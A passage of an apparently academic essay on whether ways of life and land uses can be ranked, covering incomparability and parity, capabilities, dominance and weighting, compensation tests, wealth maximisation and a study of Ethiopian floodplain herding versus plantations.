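Two flourishing lives are much harder to rank than a flourishing one and a wretched one. Suppose a herding life and a farming life are both going well, and after learning all we can about them, we think neither is better. The small-improvement argument is meant to show that the two lives may still not be equally good.

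Suppose that the farmers build a footbridge which saves each of them ten minutes' walk to the fields. The argument has three premises:

1. The farming life without the bridge is neither better nor worse than the herding life.
2. The farming life with the bridge is better than the farming life without it.
3. The farming life with the bridge is not better than the herding life.

If the two original lives were exactly equal, anything better than one would be better than the other, just as anything heavier than one of two equal weights is heavier than the other. The bridge would then make farming better than herding. But it seems absurd that a choice between two whole ways of life could depend on a footbridge. If the third premise is right, the farming life was neither better nor worse than the herding life, nor equally good.

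The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave a well-known version about careers in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Under his test, which Andersson and Herlitz quote in *Value Incommensurability*, two options are incommensurable if neither is better than the other and a third option could be better than one of them but not the other. Raz used "incommensurable" to mean that the options cannot be compared, not just that they lack a common unit.

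One objection is that perhaps farming is slightly better, and we hesitate over the footbridge only because we can't tell. Chang responds with an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of a particular pair. We can adapt her argument to the valley by imagining that the farming life improves by one sack of maize a year at a time, from near-famine to great plenty. Herding is better than farming at near-famine, and suppose farming is better at great plenty. If one of the two always had to be better, a single sack would turn farming from the worse life into the better one. That is hard to believe, so there must be amounts of maize at which neither life is better. These amounts can't all make farming exactly as good as herding, because more maize is better than less. Someone could consistently reply that there is a decisive sack and we will never know which it is, but then the value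 of a whole way of life can depend on a difference nobody would notice.

### Incomparability, parity or vagueness

Raz holds that if neither life is better and they aren't equal, then they can't be ranked against each other. On his view, it is simply false that farming is better, that herding is better or that they are equally good. Constantinescu says in *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy* (2011) that most philosophers have understood incomparability this way.

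Chang thinks Raz gave up on comparing the two lives too soon. We can make the good farming life worse in small steps, each in a single respect, until it is wretched. The good herding life is better than the wretched farming life, so the two are comparable. Chang finds it incredible that a small change in one respect could make two comparable lives incomparable. So if we reverse the steps one at a time, the herding life will still be comparable with the farming life when we get back to the good one. Yet neither good life is better than the other and they aren't equal, so they must stand in a fourth relation, which she calls parity. She also defends parity in *The possibility of parity* (2002).

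Parity is hard to picture if we imagine all lives ranked on a single scale. Chang compares it to distance. London and Glasgow are 345 miles apart by air, but neither city is ahead of the other. Two lives on a par likewise differ in value, perhaps by a large amount, though neither is better. Equally good lives would not differ in value at all.

Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that Chang's steps resemble an ancient fallacy. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else, but if we conclude that removing any number of grains never does, we end up calling a single grain a heap. The reasoning fails because "heap" is vague, and Elson argues that "comparable" is vague too. Chang had already replied to this charge that things can be more or less bald but not more or less comparable, so small changes have no scale along which to add up. This reply is incomplete,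 because a term can have unclear cases without coming in degrees. For example, it may be unclear when a boat stops being the same boat as its planks are replaced, although nothing is more or less the same boat.

Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, explains incommensurability entirely as vagueness. One of his examples is a government deciding whether to preserve a stretch of rainforest or open it to commercial exploitation. He holds preservation fixed, varies the economic benefits of exploitation from minute to enormous, and supposes that preservation is better at the low end and exploitation at the high end. In between, there may be a zone without a definite answer. Raz and Chang would say that in this zone it is false that exploitation is better and false that preservation is better. Broome thinks each claim is neither true nor false, just as it may be neither true nor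 false that a man with thinning hair is bald.

Broome argues for this from the edges of the zone. Exploitation seems unlikely to become the better policy at one exact dollar amount, so the upper edge should be blurred. For a benefit within the blur, it is false that preservation is better, but not quite false that exploitation is. Broome holds that if it is false that Y is better than X, and not false that X is better than Y, then X is better. By this rule, which he calls the collapsing principle, exploitation is already better within the blur, so the zone has a sharp edge after all. Anyone who wants a blurred edge has to give up the claim that both comparisons are definitely false in the middle.

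Broome supports the principle with the example of naming a new suburb of Canberra after a great Australian. Suppose we find it false that Wye was greater than Exe, but not false that Exe was greater than Wye. Broome says we should name the suburb after Exe without hesitating, and that this could be so obvious only if Exe was the greater Australian. That doesn't follow, because Exe has some claim to be greater and Wye has none, which may be reason enough to choose Exe even if it is not true that he was greater. Other philosophers have offered counterexamples to the principle, and Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, defends Broome's general view without it.

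The dispute remains open, but much of it does not affect claims about land. Within the zone, the claim that the newcomers' way of life is better is false according to Raz and Chang, and not true according to Broome. None of them concludes that the two ways of life are equally good, because the small-improvement argument counts against equality as much as against superiority. All three allow clear rankings outside the zone. In Broome's example, enormous benefits would make exploiting the rainforest better, even though the rainforest and the money are as different as before.

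The fact that neither way of life is better also doesn't justify replacing one with the other. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andersson and Hsieh describe a problem about careers that applies here. A government might move herders onto farms because farming isn't worse, then later move them back to herding on slightly poorer pasture because that isn't worse than farming either. Neither move gives them a worse life than the one they just left, but they end up with a worse herding life than they began with. A people that keeps its own way of life avoids this, and so has good reason to keep it even if it isn't the best one.

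### Goods that are not for sale

The arguments so far have assumed that an outsider could at least try to assess the value of a life. Raz thought that some goods depend on refusing to make certain comparisons. A man who is offered a large sum to leave his wife for a month will probably be indignant. Raz explains that part of being someone's companion is believing that companionship and money can't be compared. He says that only those who believe the same about friendship "are capable of having friends".

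Raz thinks that someone who chooses money over friendship has merely chosen a kind of life in which friendship is not available. He doesn't mean that friendship is worth more than money, because then that choice would be against reason. On this view, a family in the valley that put a price on its graves would no longer have ancestral ground, only a plot with bodies in it. Some communities have refused very large sums for land they hold sacred, and Raz's account would explain why raising the offer can make them angrier.

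Chang accepts the facts about friendship but thinks they don't establish incomparability. In *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, she imagines an eccentric billionaire who offers her a million dollars to end her friendship with Eve. In her thesis she points out that someone who judges a friendship to be worth more than a dollar doesn't lose all her friends by doing so. She also describes a job chopping weeds in the Australian outback for a million dollars, which would certainly end her closeness to Eve. Most of us think it acceptable to weigh up such a job, although the friendship and the money at stake are the same. She argues that if we may compare the two there, we may also compare them in the billionaire's case, even if accepting either offer would be wrong.

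More generally, Chang argues that a duty not to compare two things doesn't make them incomparable. I might refuse to consider an offer because I promised not to or because I have no time, but one option could still be better than the other. Chang suspects that people who say friendship and money can't be compared have noticed that friendship is a higher kind of good. She calls this emphatic comparability, and it involves a ranking. It doesn't follow that every friendship is better than every sum of money, as she shows with the example of a casual friend from the bus stop.

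Chang seems right that refusing a price doesn't show that no ranking exists. The villagers may refuse because they think the graves matter far more than the money, which is itself a ranking. Nor does a refusal show that what people are protecting is good. A slaveholder might refuse to sell his rank and honour at any price, and that refusal might well be part of what honour means to him, but his way of life would still be open to criticism. As Raz explains, though, if a good exists only while people refuse to sell it, a buyer can't acquire it by paying, and an outsider who values it at its likely price is valuing something else.

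### Kolers on full and empty land

Avery Kolers, in *Land, Conflict, and Justice* (2009), starts from these differences when judging claims to territory. He calls a people's conception of land, including what they think it is and how human beings should treat it, their "ethnogeography". Locke's theory belongs to one ethnogeography, in which land is raw material until somebody works it and then a commodity that people can divide and sell. A people that regards a mountain as an ancestor has a different one. A government that judges claims only by who has improved the land has already adopted the settlers' view of it.

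Kolers wants us to judge a people's use of land in terms of its own ethnogeography. But he accepts a people's claim only if the people can also show what he calls "plenitude". Roughly, the land must be full, meaning varied within and distinct from the places around it, and the people must intend to keep it so. A desert that looks empty to a stranger may be full to those who know its wells, tracks and sacred sites. Outsiders can check such a claim if they are willing to learn from the people who live there.

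The villagers would do well on this test because their valley has fields, fishing places and graves, and they plan to stay. Six years of tobacco would replace all this with a single crop and exhaust the soil. But the company could object that the test favours variety and permanence over uniformity and quick returns. Large uniform fields make modern farming cheap, and the company's profits could pay for variety somewhere else.

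The objection is right that plenitude isn't neutral between the company's view of land and the villagers'. Plenitude is still a fairer test than Locke's, because hunters, herders and farmers can all pass it without becoming like each other. But sometimes it can't settle a dispute. If two peoples have both filled the same land with farms, shrines and place names, both pass, and we need another principle to choose between them. Kolers can accept all this and still defend the test, but he has to give reasons for caring about full and lasting places and can't claim to have no standard of his own. Even a successful defence would show only who has a claim to the valley, not whose use of it is better.

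### Capabilities as a shared standard

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum have made the best-known modern case for a standard that applies to every society. They judge how well people live by their capabilities, meaning their real opportunities to do or be something, such as being well nourished or taking part in community life. Sen illustrates how capabilities differ from consumption with two people who eat equally little. One is starving, while the other is fasting and could have chosen to eat.

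Sen's strongest evidence that we need such a standard is that people adjust to deprivation. He cites a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5 per cent of widowers but only 2.5 per cent of widows described their health as ill or indifferent. Widows in Bengal were usually the more deprived group, and Sen concluded that they had come to expect very little. If he is right, we can't find out how well a people lives just by asking whether its members are content. This is a serious problem for Herder, because a nation's centre of happiness may depend partly on some of its members having stopped hoping for anything better.

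Nussbaum turned the approach into a list of ten central capabilities. They include a life of normal length, bodily health, freedom from violence, the use of imagination and reason, friendship, play, a relationship with animals and plants, and control over one's political and material surroundings. She thinks every society should bring each member up to a threshold on all ten, and that plenty of one capability doesn't make up for the lack of another. People remain free not to use a capability, so a monk can fast, and a village can keep its old crafts while its children also learn to read.

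The usual objection is that somebody had to choose the list, and a society that values obedience more than individual choice would have written a different one. Nussbaum's list also includes the ability to hold property in land on equal terms with others, which fits awkwardly with peoples who hold land in common and don't think individuals can own it. Sen himself declines to endorse a fixed list because he thinks each society should decide through public discussion which capabilities matter most. Nussbaum replies that her list is general and open to revision, and that people with very different religions and philosophies could accept it for their own reasons.

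A list isn't arbitrary just because someone chose it. The test is whether there are good reasons for each item and whether the people affected, including those with the least power, would accept them. Bodily health passes easily, but individual property in land does not. A defender of the list could rewrite that item to protect secure access to land in whatever form a people holds it.

An item is also no worse because a Western philosopher proposed it. In *Justice and Colonialism*, Moore (2016) warns against rejecting an idea because of its origin, and gives the rule of law and advances in medicine as examples that may benefit people anywhere. But she thinks conquest changes how people can take up such ideas. An indigenous person may find it hard to embrace the concepts of the society that dispossessed her grandparents, especially when that society used them to justify the dispossession.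 Moore holds that where one people dominates another politically and economically, we should regard cultural change as imposed, even when nobody is forced to adopt a particular belief. A standard can therefore be good without justifying one people's rule over another.

The capabilities approach ranks ways of life only in part. It can be used to judge that a society where many children die and widows go hungry is failing them, and that another society is doing better in these respects. It offers much less basis for ranking a herding people against a farming people when all the members of both are above the threshold. Its criticisms of a society also don't usually support the claims of whoever wants the land. If children in the valley die of diseases that a clinic could treat, the approach gives the province a reason to build one, but it doesn't justify the tobacco company in removing the villagers,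 who would lose control over their surroundings and probably some of their health.

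## What can be proved without choosing a standard

Sen (1985) showed in *The Standard of Living* that the capabilities approach can rank some ways of life once we have decided which things have value, even if we have not decided how valuable each one is. One life is better than another if it has more of some valued thing and no less of any other. Sen called the resulting ranking the "dominance partial ordering". It is partial because it leaves some pairs unranked.

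Tobacco and the villagers' present use of the valley are one such pair. Sen pointed out that ranking such a pair requires a further argument about relative importance.

Economists know dominance best as the Pareto principle, under which a change is an improvement if someone gains and nobody loses. The comparison is made person by person instead of standard by standard. Sen was among those who disputed the principle. He accepted its logic but doubted that people's satisfactions are the only things of value.

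### Longer lists and fewer rankings

Adding a standard to the list can remove a ranking but hardly ever creates one. Suppose use A beats use B on income and food, and we add sacred meaning to the list. If A does at least as well as B on sacred meaning, A still dominates. If A does worse, the two uses become unranked. B can't dominate A, because B is still behind on income and food.

If A beats B on income and B beats A on food, neither dominates, and adding a third standard cannot change that because both differences remain. A new standard can create a ranking only between options that tied on every earlier one. For example, two maize fields may have equal yield and income, but if one drains into the drinking water, adding water quality as a standard ranks the other higher.

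Fewer pairs of uses can also be ranked as more standards are added. If each standard were equally likely to favor either of two uses, independently of the others and with no ties, one use would dominate the other half the time with two standards, one time in eight with four, and one time in 512 with ten. Dominance is more common in practice because real standards are often related. Good soil, for example, raises both food production and income. But long disputes rarely involve a use that is worse in every way anyone cares about.

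Nobody can show that a use is better on every possible standard, because every standard has an opposite. A use that produces more food is worse by the standard of producing less. Anyone who says that a use is better on every standard must therefore mean every standard worth considering, and must defend that list. This commits them to less than choosing a single standard would, but it also lets them rig the comparison by leaving standards out. For example, a company could make tobacco come out better on every listed standard by listing only yearly income and tax revenue.

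Smoke is easy to list, because we can count less of it as better. The height of a river is harder, because high water irrigates the fields in one month and floods the houses in another. Sen noticed that such mixed cases cause trouble for dominance, and suggested looking for what makes the thing good or bad. Here, we should list the harvest and the dry houses instead of the height of the river.

### Efficiency with and without prices

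Economists who study farms and factories have found a way to measure dominance. *FARRELL's technical efficiency measurement* (Grifell-Tatjé and Lovell 2004) describes the career of Michael Farrell, the Cambridge economist who published the method in 1957. Farrell divided efficiency into two parts. Technical efficiency depends on how much input a producer could save while still making the same product. Allocative efficiency depends on whether the producer uses inputs in the cheapest proportions. Market prices matter only for allocative efficiency (Aparicio 2013).

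Suppose that three farms grow the same maize, and that a day's work costs $2.

| Farm | Land per tonne | Work per tonne | Cost per tonne if land rents at $100 a hectare | Cost per tonne if land rents at $200 a hectare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill Farm | 1.0 hectare | 50 days | $200 | $300 |
| River Farm | 0.8 hectares | 40 days | $160 | $240 |
| Wood Farm | 0.5 hectares | 60 days | $170 | $220 |

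River Farm dominates Hill Farm because it grows a tonne with less land and less work. It uses 80 per cent as much of each, so Hill Farm's technical efficiency is 80 per cent. We can work this out without knowing any prices.

Neither River Farm nor Wood Farm dominates the other, since River Farm uses less work and Wood Farm uses less land. River Farm is cheaper when land rents at $100 a hectare, and Wood Farm is cheaper at $200. At the higher rent, River Farm's allocative efficiency is Wood Farm's cost divided by River Farm's, or about 92 per cent. Hill Farm's overall efficiency is then 80 per cent of that, or about 73 per cent.

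Even the technical score depends on a choice of what to count. If River Farm saves land and work by using a pesticide that kills the fish, and we count dead fish as a cost, it no longer dominates Hill Farm. Counting days of work as a cost is also a choice, which is reasonable for hired labour but less so for a planting festival that the villagers look forward to all year. As with any list of standards, the more inputs and outputs we count, the fewer farms we can call wasteful.

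Locke's ten-to-one ratio is a score of this kind that counts only one input, land. Once we also count hours of work, the English ploughman dominates the American hunter only if he works no longer for each meal, and Locke doesn't say whether that is true.

### Weights depend on scales

The usual way to rank uses that don't dominate each other is to give each standard a weight and add up the weighted scores. Suppose use A yields $900 and 2.0 units of food energy per hectare, and use B yields $600 and 2.4 units. A committee agrees that food matters more than money and gives food energy a weight of 0.7 and money a weight of 0.3.

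A weighted total can't add dollars to food energy, so it has to put both on a common scale. One common method divides each use's score by the larger of the two scores on that measure. Use A then scores 1 for money and 0.83 for energy, while use B scores 0.67 and 1. With weights of 0.3 for money and 0.7 for energy, B wins by 0.90 to 0.88. Another method divides by the smaller score. A then scores 1.5 for money and 1 for energy, B scores 1 and 1.2, and A wins by 1.15 to 1.14. The yields and weights are the same in both calculations, so the change of scale alone reverses the ranking.

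The two methods pick different winners because they put different prices on food. A earns $300 more than B and produces 0.4 units less food energy, so A is better if a unit is worth less than $750 and B is better if it is worth more. Dividing by the larger score makes a unit worth $875, and dividing by the smaller makes it worth $700. The committee's 0.7 has no definite meaning until someone fixes the scale, so choosing it did not settle how much food matters, although the committee thought it did.

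Adding a use that ranks last can also change which use ranks first. Suppose someone proposes use C, which yields $90 and 3.0 units of energy. The committee still divides by the largest figure, which for energy is now 3.0. B was ahead of A without C, but now A scores 0.77, B 0.76 and C 0.73. The committee could have avoided both problems by asking how many dollars a unit of food energy is worth, which is a harder question but a clear one.

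Weighting everyone equally is still a choice of standard. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, compared adding up different people's satisfactions to taking a temperature with many thermometers that work on different principles. He wrote that any total needs weights, that a weight of one for everybody is just one possible set, and that he saw no relevant reason to prefer one set to another. People do give reasons for weights, such as that a dollar matters more to the poor, so his last claim is too strong as a general rule. But such reasons come from a standard and can't be derived by arithmetic.

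Comparing uses by which one wins on more standards requires no weights, but the resulting ranking can be circular. Suppose that tobacco earns the most, then maize, then grazing. Maize produces the most food, then grazing, then tobacco. Grazing leaves the most water in the river, then tobacco, then maize. Tobacco then beats maize on two of the three standards, maize beats grazing on two, and grazing beats tobacco on two. The method can also be manipulated, because a company that wants to grow tobacco can split income into sales and tax revenue to gain an extra win.

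People who disagree about weights may still agree about a ranking, and the more they agree about trade-offs, the more uses they can rank. If every member of the committee thinks a unit of food energy is worth somewhere between $200 and $600, they all prefer A, because all their values are below $750. They have ranked two uses that dominance left unranked, without agreeing on a price. *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness* (Miyagishima and Yoshida, 2026) studies incomplete rankings for problems such as pandemics, where people disagree about how much inequality matters. *Value driven multidimensional welfare analysis* (Argyris, 2023) adds information about trade-offs to measure overall welfare in 31 European countries, which dominance can rank only in part.

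### The owner and the highest-valued use

A market seems to solve the problem of weights, since buyers and sellers each decide what a thing is worth to them. The land goes to its "highest-valued use", the use someone will pay the most for. This works well enough for two maize growers bidding for a field, but it can fail when one party's whole life depends on the land.

Suppose a mining company wants another valley, where a community lives. If the community had to buy the valley, its members could raise at most $2 million. If it already owned the valley, it would accept no less than $50 million to leave. Economists call these amounts its willingness to pay and its willingness to accept. The company expects a profit of $10 million from the ore, so it would pay up to $10 million for the valley and would sell it for anything above that.

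If the law gives the valley to the mine, the community can't buy it with $2 million, so the mine is the highest-valued use. If the law gives the valley to the community, the mine can't buy it with $10 million, so the highest-valued use is to leave the valley as it is. Neither side is mistaken or lying about what the valley is worth to them. The highest-valued use depends on who owned the valley to begin with, which is usually what the two sides are fighting about.

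The gap between $2 million and $50 million can arise because people can't pay more than they have, while nothing similarly limits what they may refuse. We should also expect a wide gap if money can't replace the valley, but a gap would make little sense for the mine, which wants the valley only for the profit. Researchers have measured such gaps for many goods, though an economist might still find this one suspicious, and some of it could be bargaining.

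An auction wouldn't be neutral either. Any bid above $2 million for the mine would win, but holding an auction assumes that the community doesn't already own the valley. The market standard can't settle who owns the valley, because it can rank the two uses only after ownership is settled.

### Compensation that nobody has to pay

Most large changes in land use leave somebody worse off, so they don't count as improvements under the Pareto principle. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a test for such cases. A change passes if those who gain could fully compensate those who lose and still be better off. In *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, an entry in a dictionary of law and economics, Feldman explains that Kaldor's example was Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which made bread cheaper and harmed landowners. The repeal was an improvement if bread buyers could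 have made up the landowners' losses and still come out ahead.

The gainers don't have to pay anything. Kaldor thought that whether to compensate the landowners was a political question, on which economists had no special authority. Hicks hoped this approach would save welfare economics from the charge that its conclusions depend on whether the economist is a liberal or a socialist, a Christian or a pagan. He feared that economists who accepted this charge could use it as an excuse to avoid live issues.

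The Kaldor-Hicks test is attractive because a country that blocked every change with a loser would never build a railway, and over many changes most people might gain more than they lost. But this defence works only if the losses are spread around. It fails for villagers who lose their only valley to a company that could have paid them but didn't. If the company does pay enough for everyone to leave willingly, the change is a Pareto improvement, and the Kaldor-Hicks test is unnecessary.

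Lozada (2021) shows that a change that increases total goods can pass the test even though it makes everyone worse off. For example, a province might replace a village's tools with a larger stock of ploughs and nets, but give the ploughs to the fishers and the nets to the farmers. Everyone would be worse off until they swapped, but the change would pass because they could swap.

### Scitovsky's reversal

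Two years after Kaldor and Hicks published their test, Tibor Scitovsky found that it can give contradictory results. Feldman shows this with a diagram, but it can also be shown with numbers. Suppose a farmer thinks a sack of maize is worth two baskets of fish, and a fisher thinks a basket of fish is worth two sacks of maize. Under a maize plan, their valley yields 20 sacks and 10 baskets. The farmer gets 5 sacks, and the fisher gets the other 15 sacks and all 10 baskets. Under a fish plan, the valley yields 10 sacks and 20 baskets. The fisher gets 5 baskets, and the farmer gets the other 15 baskets and all 10 sacks.

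A change from the maize plan to the fish plan helps the farmer and hurts the fisher, but it passes the test because he could give her 13 of his 15 baskets and leave them both better off. She would then have 18 baskets, which she values as much as 36 sacks, compared with the equivalent of 35 under the maize plan. He would still have 10 sacks and 2 baskets, far more than the 5 sacks he started with.

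But suppose they already have the fish plan and are thinking of changing back. The fisher would gain from the change, and could give the farmer 13 of her 15 sacks. He would then have 18 sacks, worth 36 baskets to him, compared with the equivalent of 35 under the fish plan. She would keep 2 sacks and 10 baskets, which is much better for her than the 5 baskets she has under the fish plan. So the maize plan passes too, and by this test each plan is better than the other.

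This happens because each plan produces mostly what the poorer person likes. The valley that grows more maize belongs mainly to someone who prefers fish, and the valley with more fish belongs mainly to someone who prefers maize. The value of a plan's gains depends on who has the goods, just as the highest-valued use of the mining valley depended on who owned it.

Scitovsky proposed testing both directions. A change counts as an improvement only if the gainers could compensate the losers and the losers could not have made everybody better off by paying to keep things as they were. This test removes the contradiction by leaving the two plans unranked. It also leaves the uses of the mining valley unranked, because whether the community or the mining company holds the valley, the other can't offer enough to get it.

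Paul Samuelson objected in 1950 that Scitovsky's remedy still depends on how people happen to share the goods. If the farmer gave the fisher 13 baskets, the fish plan would pass Scitovsky's test against the maize plan, although the valley would produce the same goods as before. Samuelson wanted a plan to count as better only if it could do better for everyone however people shared its output. Neither plan meets this condition, because the maize plan would be better if the farmer owned nearly everything and the fish plan would be better if the fisher did. Samuelson's condition is dominance again, with every possible way of sharing in place of the standards, so it too leaves many pairs of plans unranked.

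According to *Scitovsky reversals and practical benefit-cost analysis*, lawyers and philosophers have used the reversal to question whether anyone should rely on benefit-cost analysis. That objection goes too far for small projects. Feldman explains that adding up gains and losses in money causes no contradiction if the change leaves relative prices as they were. A new footbridge, for example, won't alter the price of maize. He is much less comfortable with large changes. Robin Boadway found in 1974 that the dollar total can be positive both for a move and for the move back, even where neither passes the Kaldor-Hicks test. Replacing a valley's whole economy is a large change for the people who live there, even if it is small relative to the national economy.

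Hicks admitted that an economy can be efficient in indefinitely many ways, which differ in how people share the wealth. For land, this is the most important limitation of efficiency. An economy can be efficient in his sense whether a valley belongs to the community or to the mine, so we can't use efficiency to choose between them.

### Wealth as a standard

In the 1970s the American legal scholar Richard Posner proposed that judges should decide cases to maximise wealth. By wealth he meant the dollar value of everything in a society, measured by what people would pay for things they don't have or ask for things they do. His proposal made the market standard a principle of justice and allowed courts to imitate the market where no sale takes place.

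In *Is Wealth a Value?* (1980), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin answered Posner with a story. Derek owns a book that he would sell for $2, and Amartya would pay $3 for it. A tyrant takes the book from Derek without paying him and gives it to Amartya. Society now has more wealth in Posner's sense, because the book belongs to the person who would pay more for it. Dworkin asked whether society is better off in any respect, even one that other considerations outweigh.

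He then supposed that Derek is poor and ill, that the book is one of his few comforts, and that he would sell it only because he needs medicine, while Amartya is rich and might read the book some day. The extra dollar now seems to reflect Amartya's wealth, and nothing good seems to have happened to offset even part of Derek's loss. If the two had agreed on a sale, both would have been better off, but the improvement would lie in their getting what they wanted, not in the rise in wealth.

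Dworkin also saw that we can't use the theory to assign rights from the start, as Posner wanted to. Whether a woman's labour is worth more to her or to an employer may depend on whether he has to hire her or she has to buy her freedom, because a slave with no money can't outbid her owner. Before rights can go to the highest bidder, someone must already have decided who has the right to her labour, and therefore who has the means to bid.

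Posner (1980), in *The Value of Wealth*, still defended his principle both as an ethically attractive guide to policy and as a good explanation of many rules made by judges. The best case for it is probably that wealth tends to accompany other good things. Rich societies usually have more food and better medicine, and people who want to get rich in a free market have to offer something that others want. This is a good reason to care about wealth, but only as a rough sign of welfare. Where the two differ, as they do for Derek, we should follow welfare.

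Economists have attacked the principle as well. Glick and Lozada argue that scholars of law and economics usually claim to follow Kaldor and Hicks, but in practice use a nineteenth-century method of adding up money gains. They consider both approaches unworkable, and the older one worse. Their criticism means that anyone who claims to have found the "efficient" use should say which test it passed and who owned what at the start, though it doesn't show that wealth is irrelevant to the use of land.

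### Deciding without a common scale

Even if dominance leaves most serious disputes unranked, and money ranks them only after someone has settled who owns what, the rest is not a matter of taste, according to *Weak comparability of values as a foundation for ecological economics* (Martinez-Alier, Munda and O'Neill, 1998). The paper rejects "strong comparability", the view that a single comparative term can rank all options. It defends "weak comparability", the view that values conflict and no common measure removes the conflict, but people can still choose rationally by using judgement.

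Part of the argument comes from Geach's point that "good" needs a noun. A place can be a good habitat, an ugly landscape and a poor site for a port, and we can compare it with other places in each of these respects. It doesn't follow that places can also be ranked as better or worse in general, and anyone who wants such a ranking has to say how the respects combine.

Martinez-Alier and colleagues take their main example from the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath, who wrote about planned economies after the First World War. Two factories make the same goods in the same quantity. One needs 200 workers and 100 tonnes of coal, and the other needs 300 workers and 40 tonnes. Neither factory uses less of both, so in a market, which one does better depends on the prices of coal and labour. Neurath argued that a planner also has to ask whether water or solar power will replace coal, and whether later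 generations will freeze if this one burns too much. He saw no way to reduce all this to a single unit.

The economist Ludwig von Mises replied that economic calculation is impossible without market prices. He was right that prices contain much information that no planner could easily collect, such as how badly other factories need the coal. But people who haven't been born yet can't bid for coal, so its price reflects their needs only if someone alive today expects to profit from meeting them or chooses to care. One can therefore treat prices as evidence of present scarcity and still think that the decision requires more.

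The method that Martinez-Alier and colleagues recommend, multi-criteria evaluation, begins with a table of the options and how each does on every standard. The entries need not be numbers. Here is one for the villagers' valley, with some new options and invented figures:

| Use of the valley | Yearly income | Food grown | Graves | Soil after six years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present use | $50,000 | Plenty | Kept | Good |
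| Present use with the river weed cleared | $55,000 | Plenty, with more fish | Kept | Good |
| Tobacco everywhere | $400,000 | None | Lost | Exhausted |
| Tobacco everywhere except the burial hillside | $360,000 | None | Kept | Exhausted off the hillside |
| Tobacco on a quarter of the fields | $120,000 | Enough for the village | Kept | A quarter exhausted |

Dominance rules out only the present use, because clearing the weed is better for income and food and no worse for anything else in the table. To narrow the options further, the people deciding need to say something about trade-offs, and they can begin with what they refuse to trade. Under a veto threshold, a bad enough result on one standard rules out an option whatever its other merits. If losing the graves is unacceptable, planting tobacco everywhere is ruled out. If the village must still be able to grow its own food after six years,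 sparing only the hillside is also ruled out.

Two uses remain, so the villagers only have to decide whether an extra $65,000 a year for six years is worth losing some food and a quarter of their soil. They may still disagree about this, but they can decide it without assigning a monetary value to graves.

Cost-benefit analysis would instead add up everything in the table in money, so a large enough gain in income could make up for any loss. Martinez-Alier and colleagues call such methods completely compensatory, and they think they are wrong for losses that nothing can replace. They mention the Uwa of Colombia, who declared their land sacred to keep out foreign oil companies. A method can block the trade of sacredness for money without ranking sacredness highest, as long as it treats the two as different kinds of value, so that more of one doesn't automatically make up for a loss of the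 other.

If the villagers turn down the tobacco on a quarter of their fields, their choice gives us one comparison, and a common scale would need a consistent set of them. A critic may say that the villagers have set a price anyway, since they must value the soil and food at more than $65,000 a year, and that an analyst could have asked them for the figure at the beginning. But turning down one exchange doesn't commit them to accepting a higher offer, let alone to using the same price for a different field.

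A more serious problem with vetoes is that somebody has to decide who may use them. Martinez-Alier and colleagues don't believe a formula can solve a conflict between standards, and they put more weight on an open process in which the people affected take part. That seems right, but power as well as judgement could affect the outcome of such a process. The company could veto any use that earns less than $300,000 a year, just as the villagers veto the loss of their graves and soil. No use in the table meets both conditions, so the two sides would have to argue about whose veto should stand.

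## The same land measured by different standards

Researchers have measured real disputes much like the invented one over the valley. Some of their results show only that the promoters of a new use were wrong by their own standard, although people often cite the results as proof that "better use" depends on who is measuring. If a government builds a dam to raise national income and income falls, the dam was a mistake by the government's own standard. The results help settle whether better use depends on a standard only when both sides' figures are right and the ranking still changes with the standard.

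### Projects that failed on their own terms

Until the 1960s, the Afar herders of north-eastern Ethiopia brought their cattle, camels, sheep and goats to the floodplain of the Awash River in the dry season and moved to the surrounding plains when it rained. Ethiopian governments then turned much of the floodplain into irrigated cotton and sugar plantations. Senior officials regarded herding as primitive and unproductive, and thought its comparison with plantation farming too obvious to need measuring. *Counting the costs* (Behnke and Kerven 2013) compares the two uses in Ethiopian birr per hectare.

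They began with the fodder that a hectare of floodplain grows in a year, which earlier surveys put at three to six tonnes. From this they worked out how many animals the hectare could feed for six months. They then added up the value of the milk and surviving young, including what the herders' families consumed, and subtracted costs such as family labour, valued at rural wages. The table compares their results for herding with those for the plantations in 2008–09, when a dollar bought about 11 birr.

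| Use of the floodplain | Net return per hectare, 2008–09 (birr) |
|---|---|
| Herding | 5,970 to 11,923 |
| Raw cotton, former state farm under a private investor | 3,089 |
| Raw cotton, well-run cooperative of an Afar clan | 6,774 |
| Raw cane, Metahara state sugar estate | 8,744 |
| Ginned cotton, the same cooperative | 30,714 |
| Raw sugar and molasses, Metahara | 49,981 |

State cotton farming did worst. The largest state farm lost money in seven of the eleven years from 1980 to 1990. Once Behnke and Kerven included overheads and the cost of reclaiming soil that irrigation had made salty, the average loss was 2,412 birr per hectare a year. They describe this as "a country investing in making itself poorer". The government had wanted the farm to make money, so one can call it a failure without adopting the herders' values.

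Sugar cane did better, but it still earned less than herding in six of the eight years Behnke and Kerven could compare, and only slightly more in the other two. They used the higher estimate for herding because Metahara has unusually good land. Their summary calls herding "consistently more profitable" than either crop, which slightly overstates these results.

The result for herding depends heavily on the assumption that the herds could not have survived without the floodplain. They spent only about half the year there, but Behnke and Kerven use this assumption to credit the floodplain with everything the herds produced all year. If half the herds could have survived elsewhere, taking a hectare would have cost the herders only about 3,000 to 6,000 birr a year, and both the cooperative's cotton and Metahara's cane would have returned more per hectare than herding in 2008–09. Both sides can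 therefore use the same standard and still disagree about what would happen to the animals. There is some evidence for the assumption: a drought in 1972–73 killed thousands of people and animals after the herders had lost much of the floodplain. Behnke and Kerven also left out the guns and ammunition that some herders need, which would lower the return to herding, and the loads that their animals carry, which would raise it, because they couldn't estimate either.

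Behnke and Kerven review a few studies from elsewhere in Africa that had similar results. In eastern Mauritania the existing mixture of uses, including herding, returned six to thirteen times as much as the intensive sorghum farming that aid agencies recommended. In northern Nigeria the gains from irrigation made up for at most about 15 per cent of what people downstream lost when the floodplain received less water. Behnke and Kerven don't claim that this is a general rule, because so few people have made such comparisons.

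### The same accounts with a different ranking

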